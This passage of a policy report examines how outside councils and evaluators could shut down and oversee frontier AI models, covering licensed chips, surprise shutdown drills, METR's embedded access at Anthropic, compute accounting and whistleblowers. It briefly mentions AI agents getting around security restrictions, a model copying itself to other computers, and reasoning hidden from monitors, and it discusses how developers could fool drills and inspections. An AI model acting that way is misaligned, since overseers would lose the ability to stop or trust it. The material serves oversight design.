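Cryptographers have also looked for methods that don't need special hardware. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses *shared model governance*, in which several parties each hold part of a model and can run it only if all of them agree. *CryptGPU* (2021) describes a way for three parties to compute a model's output together without any of them learning its weights, provided at most one of them tries to snoop. This is much slower than running a model normally. Using mathematics alone to prove that a company has followed the rules is also slow, and IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls it "egregiously expensive" for AI.

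*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a kind of splitting that takes less computation, for models that many participants train and run together, each handling only some of the weights. The system keeps changing the weights without changing the output, so that pieces collected at different times don't fit together. But the design assumes no participant has more than a small share of the computing power. A leading developer has nearly all of it, so it would first have to hand most of its machines to others.

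| Mechanism | State in December 2026 | Who could stop a model with it |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room | In use for OpenAI's research | OpenAI |
| Sentry | A reference design from Nvidia, with companies adopting the platform | The company that runs the agents |
| Confidential computing | On sale | Whoever controls the decryption key |
| Offline compute licences | Proposed | Whoever signs the licences |
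| FlexHEGs | Proposed | Whoever sets and updates the rules |

A council could therefore start today with confidential chips and a shared key if it accepted some risk from physical attacks, but no developer has offered it that role.

### Wrongful stops and pressure on keyholders

A system that stops by default will sometimes stop when nothing is wrong. This wastes time and money in a research experiment, but if a hospital uses the model to read scans, someone could be injured when the model's licence lapses at three in the morning. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to describe a kill switch as a set of actions that "stop, isolate, and safely degrade" a system, according to Hall, and Kahana considers a switch useless to a company that hasn't decided in advance how to respond.

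Research systems can reasonably fail closed, as Control Room does. Customer services could instead fall back on an older model that the council has approved for a longer period. Customers would lose some quality but keep the service, which would make it easier for the council to refuse a renewal. The fallback doesn't help if the older model has the same flaw, so the council would need to be able to stop that model too.

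Wrongful stops can also be deliberate. A competitor, or a government hostile to the developer, might pressure keyholders to refuse approval. Under the three-of-five rule, it would have to sway three keyholders, the same number needed to approve a dangerous model. If the keyholders live in different countries, no single court or police force can easily compel three of them. But a government may object to foreigners holding keys to a company it considers vital to national security. Two keyholders at home, two in allied countries and one from an international scientific body might be an acceptable compromise, since no country would then have three.

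A version of the pledge with these controls might read: "Our new models run only on approved chips, under seven-day licences. Three of the council's five keyholders must sign each renewal, and may sign up to two days early. Any two keyholders can immediately stop a model for 72 hours. If a licence lapses, customers move to an older model that the council has approved for a year. We keep no unencrypted copy of any model's weights."

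### Copies the switch doesn't reach

The promise in the last sentence of that pledge is the easiest to break. If the developer trained the model in the ordinary way and encrypted the weights afterward, it had an unencrypted copy for months. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training on confidential chips from the start would reduce the risk that the developer kept a copy, but proving that no other copy exists is a separate and harder problem. The developer could also train a new model on the halted one's past answers, which might reproduce much of its ability without using the encrypted file.

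Shutdown is even harder once a copy of the model has left the company. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. Meta sent requests to take copies down, but the file continued to circulate. If a dangerous model leaked like this, or copied itself to other people's computers, the council would have nothing to switch off. Hall reports that Vermeer has explored using "hunter/killer" AI agents to find and disrupt a rogue system. Hall calls this far more speculative than cutting a cable.

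Developers of *open-weight* models give up the shutdown switch on purpose, by publishing the model file for anyone to download. They have good reasons to do so, since outside researchers can then study the model and users don't depend on one company. After publication, a website can delete its copy and a cloud company can refuse to run the model for customers, but nobody can stop it on machines that other people own.

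Licences in the chips could in theory restore some control, because they restrict the computer instead of the model file. *The Open-Weight Paradox* counts this in favour of flexHEGs, since safety would no longer depend on who is allowed to have a model. But whoever signed the licences would then have power over everyone who owns a powerful chip, a much larger transfer of control than any developer could promise. The control would also be incomplete. *The Closing Window* warns that chips spread among many small owners are hard to bring back under control, and suggests that governments steer small buyers toward renting computing power from large, trackable data centres.

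A developer that wants a council to be able to shut down its models has to stop publishing their weights before the council receives its keys. If it published the weights the day before, the council's signatures would control only the developer's own copy.

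## How outsiders can check that control has moved

A developer could publicly give five keyholders their shares of a key and still keep an unencrypted copy of the model. To verify the example pledge, outsiders would have to confirm that the council's legal power exists, that the switch works, that the council sees what it needs to, and that nothing runs outside the arrangement.

Outsiders can check the legal power mostly by reading documents. Anyone can order a copy of a company's certificate of incorporation from Delaware, and a lawyer can quickly tell whether the council's veto is in it. Contracts are harder to check because companies often keep them private, as OpenAI has done with the agreement that gives its Foundation's safety committee an approval right. A published contract may also have an unpublished side letter that cancels much of it. The council's lawyers can ask the chief executive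 to certify in writing that no such letter exists, which would at least give the council grounds to sue if the certification proved false.

Showing that nothing runs outside the arrangement is much harder, because no number of clean inspections can rule out a hidden server. Outsiders can at most limit how much the developer could be hiding.

### Surprise drills

The council can test a shutdown switch by using it without warning. It picks a job at random, sends the order and times how long the model takes to stop. The council should decide beforehand what counts as a pass. For example, it could require that the model produces no more output for the job after 60 seconds and that nobody restarts the job under another name.

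Suppose the switch fails with probability *q* each time, independently of earlier attempts. The chance that *n* drills all succeed is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that they reveal the problem is

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

A switch that never works will fail its first drill, so OpenAI might have learned from a single test that its automatic stop would not end the September run. A switch that fails only sometimes takes more drills to detect. If it fails one time in ten, it has a 5.2% chance of passing 28 drills in a row and about a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of passing 29. After 29 drills without a failure, the council can therefore rule out a failure rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. This means that a switch that bad would rarely have such a good record, not that the switch is 95% likely to be reliable.

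| Failure rate to rule out | Clean drills needed | Time at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 29 | 7 months |
| 5% | 59 | 14 months |
| 1% | 299 | Nearly 6 years |

The count should restart after a failure, and probably after any large change to the developer's software, since the earlier drills tested the old version. Drills on training runs cause fairly little disruption because a halted run loses only the work done since its last checkpoint. For customer services, the council could test a small share of the traffic.

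These figures hold only if the switch behaves the same way in a drill as in a real dispute. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during it, so the cars passed in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on the road.

Suppose a developer plans to obey drills and ignore real orders, and can tell them apart 98% of the time. Then 29 drills would expose it with probability 1 − 0.98²⁹, or about 44%. If it can always tell them apart, no number of drills will expose it. The council can make drills harder to recognize by making them identical to real orders and leaving some in force for a day or two, since drills that always ended after ten minutes would be easy to spot. But the developer will know when it is in a billion-dollar dispute with the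 council, and the council can't fake that. Drills therefore test the engineering well but give little evidence of whether management would obey a real order.

### METR inside Anthropic

The council also needs to know when to use the switch. The best evidence on what an outsider can learn comes from METR, which began work inside Anthropic in October 2026.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

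Anthropic says in its announcement that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Under the arrangement, it shows the evidence to evaluators, who in return publish reasoned conclusions. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

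Excluding architecture could leave an important gap. Monitoring often relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. A developer could change the architecture so that the model does more of its reasoning in numbers that people can't read. METR might notice the effects in other ways, but it would have no right to see the design.

METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction if it doesn't reveal the withheld information. Other evaluators get less, because Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

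| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third (METR) | Access close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Under SecureBio's published principles, developers "have no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio can keep to that principle in this review only if Anthropic doesn't use its right of approval to suppress unfavorable findings. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

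These terms followed a dispute. In September Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article, cited two people with knowledge of the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. Anthropic replied that the article did not accurately describe all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

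The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems for internal data. METR called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026). An evaluator with access to several developers would be an even more attractive target. But employees are less likely to report a problem to evaluators while a colleague is watching. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

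### OpenAI's version

OpenAI tried a more restricted arrangement in the summer, when METR and Redwood Research tested the monitoring of its internal agents. The evaluators found the weaknesses described earlier and a way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the arrangement.

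| | Anthropic, from October 2026 | OpenAI pilot, July 21 to August 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six from METR | One each from METR and Redwood |
| Working conditions | Office space and company hardware | Accompanied on site, on devices that never left it |
| Access | Internal systems, with some exclusions | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
| What the public gets | METR's own assessments | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
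| Redactions | METR can disclose and dispute them | Evaluators could not independently disclose them |

The last row shows the most important difference for a reader. Readers who see marked redactions know that something is missing and can ask about it. Under the pilot's terms, an uncut summary and a heavily cut one could look the same. But the comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because its pilot came before the September pledges, and METR and Redwood expected more openness in future. OpenAI has since said that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

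An earlier investigation showed how easily an outsider can work from an incomplete record. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The gaps may have had an innocent cause, but the investigators got the additional transcripts because they knew enough to notice that some were missing, and a part-time council might not have.

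### What reaches the public

On November 5, METR published the results of an eleven-week study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

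Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR conceded that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. An earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models involved far less secrecy. That report had five redactions, and METR assessed their scope, the reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with Anthropic.

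Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a good reason to hide a training method from rivals, but a weaker one to hide it from a council or agency that keeps secrets. The example pledge could let the council see the unredacted version.

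McCandlish also said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators. The study's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories announced in October, so the study doesn't show how the October terms will work.

Evaluators also leave out some criticism by choice. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. To its credit, METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers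 can't learn from the report which developer is the most careless.

### When a reviewer disagrees

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May METR wrote in a review, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR thought was too small and too imprecisely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

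METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests and several months of public use had produced no sign that the model could automate research in any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

The review didn't interrupt use of the model, which customers already had. Its practical effect was on the text of the report, which METR expected Anthropic to revise. If a council had held a veto and insisted on adequate evidence, it would have delayed a model that METR considered safe in this respect, so the case doesn't show that a veto would have prevented harm. But Anthropic released the model on an argument that its reviewer rejected, and the later evidence could have suggested that the model was unsafe.

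A second disagreement came closer to one of Anthropic's own triggers. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of the report called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. Someone reading only the public statement could not have known the figure was so close to 2.

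Anthropic's conditional promises to delay apply to models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, so whether they apply may depend on whether the speedup is "not yet 2" or "about 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy seemed to have been crossed already. Under the policy, however, Anthropic decides whether that threshold has been crossed.

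A developer could let the evaluator delay training without giving it a full veto. It could promise that if the evaluator finds a risk report inadequate, the next large training run waits until the developer has fixed the report or the safety council has voted to proceed. The council, which has wider responsibilities, would settle the dispute. The evaluator would also have to be more careful, because a harsh review could delay the developer by weeks.

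### Six people and a laboratory

In comments published by Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access but argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said that evaluators with employee-level access have as many documents to read as an employee does, and that a small team that also designs its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners at large banks, but Krell noted that those banks get bigger teams and rotating staff. He called the arrangement a pilot and wanted the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities.

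He is right that six people can't check everything, but a small team can learn a lot about a specific question. The METR study took fewer than three full-time people and produced what may be the best outside estimate of how fast a leading developer is progressing. In the same collection of comments, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

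Hiring more evaluators is also difficult. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it had struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Developers compete for the same people. METR also used to disclaim any auditing role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

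Outsiders also get all of this access only if the developer invites them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

### Looking for hidden activity

Even an evaluator who can read everything on a developer's network sees only the systems the developer has connected to it. A model the developer says it has halted could still be running elsewhere.

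Most research on detecting unauthorised AI activity concerns treaties between countries. In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues examined ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. Many of these methods would be easier to use on a single American company, because a court can order the company to produce its records. But they might miss a halted model that someone has quietly restarted, because restarting it may not require a new training run or data centre.

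**Accounting for computing power.** Advanced AI needs scarce, expensive chips, so an auditor can compare the chips a developer owns and rents with the computing it reports. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40% of that in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 29 days. If the auditor can account for all but 5% of the chips, the same run would take about 19 months on the missing 5,000, so the developer couldn't use them to complete a hidden run of that size within a single quarter.

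Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on two servers that each have eight 80-gigabyte chips. Those 16 chips are 0.016% of the total, and no audit is likely to be that precise. Accounting for chips can therefore limit secret training but not small-scale secret use. Sixteen chips could run some agents, though they couldn't serve millions of customers.

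An auditor could start this work today with invoices, job logs and electricity meters. A developer might claim that chips missing from the logs were idle, but the auditor could check this against the meters because busy chips use much more power. A rival could learn from the totals how much computing power the developer puts into each model, so the auditor would have to keep them confidential.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips occasionally store a short mathematical fingerprint of the weights they hold. The developer would also keep a record of each training run. An inspector would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, rerun parts of the recorded training and check that the results match. Weights that don't match any declared run would be evidence of an undeclared run.

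The formula for the drills also applies to this sample. If a hidden run used 5% of the chips, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. To have the same chance of finding one of the 16 chips running a halted model, the inspector would have to check about 17,000 of the 100,000 chips. And the sample covers only chips that the inspector knows about.

Chips on sale today can sign a statement about the software they are running, but creating a full training record that both the developer and the inspector trust is still a research project. Fingerprints of the weights reveal almost nothing about them, but rerunning part of the training exposes code and data, so it would have to happen on machines inside the developer's building that the inspector can trust.

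A monitoring device on the network cables could detect training on machines that the developer says it uses for customers, because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while answers to customers are mostly short pieces of text. A device at the edge of the data centre could also detect a terabyte of weights leaving. If the connection allowed only 10 megabytes a second, the transfer would take about 28 hours, leaving time to investigate, but a person could carry the weights out on a drive much faster.

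Companies already monitor their own networks, but nobody has yet built a monitoring device that both a developer and a suspicious outsider would trust. A device that records only the volume and timing of traffic reveals little beyond how busy the machines are, while one that can decrypt the traffic could expose customers' conversations and the developer's methods.

Inspectors on site can count chips, compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records and put seals on machines that are supposed to be off. They could do this now with the developer's permission or a legal order. They would learn about the site's layout and equipment, but experience from arms control suggests how to limit what they see. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived near a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what came out of the gate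 without needing to see how the factory worked.

The main weakness of inspections is that inspectors look only where they are told to. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed regular international inspections of its declared nuclear material while it pursued a secret weapons programme, partly at the same site. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be hard to hide because it draws about as much power as a small city, but two servers need only about 20 kilowatts and could be hidden in a cupboard.

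### Whistleblowers

The methods that rely on machines are weakest against a small hidden operation, but someone inside the company might still know about it, and a secret is more likely to get out when more people share it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 2% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. A secret training run that needs 50 people would then come out within a year with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If five people secretly restarted a halted model, the probability would be about 10%. Better protection and rewards for people who report could raise it. If each of the five had a 20% chance of reporting, the probability would be about 67%.

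Employees have had reasons to stay quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers allowed it to cancel the vested shares of departing staff who refused to promise never to criticise the company. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. A researcher with millions of dollars in shares may also hesitate to damage the company that issued them.

California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, but these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. An engineer whose manager tells her to restart a halted model may not be one of them. The state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, so it would cover such a report from her if the developer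 had written the example pledge into its SB 53 framework.

A whistleblower could reveal almost any trade secret, so the developer should want a safe channel for reports. The example pledge could let any employee report to the council directly and confidentially. It could also set aside $10 million for the first person who proves that a halted model ran. False reports would waste some of the council's time, but the council could check many of them against job logs and power records.

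### Using several methods together

Each method misses something, so the best-known recent proposal combines them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers for checking rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues conclude that countries could eventually verify compliance this way, but many of the technologies still need to be built or tested against determined cheating. They also call for safeguards against abuse, since whoever runs such a system would learn a lot about everyone else's AI.

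| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | Trade secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for computing power | Usable now | How much computing power goes into each model |
| Signed hardware records | Partly on sale; full training records are still research | Few from fingerprints; code and data if an inspector reruns the training |
| Network monitoring | Common inside companies; no device that both sides trust | Traffic patterns, or everything if decrypted |
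| Site inspection | Usable now, with consent or a legal order | Equipment and layout |
| Whistleblowers | Usable now, with patchy legal protection | Potentially any |

Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of missing a hidden training run. If they fail independently, the chance that all six miss it is only 1.6%. But the developer can defeat several layers with one decision. If it buys chips through another company and installs them in an undeclared building, the three layers that depend on monitored chips cannot detect the run. The chance of missing the run rises to 12.5%, and its discovery then depends on the people who know about the building.
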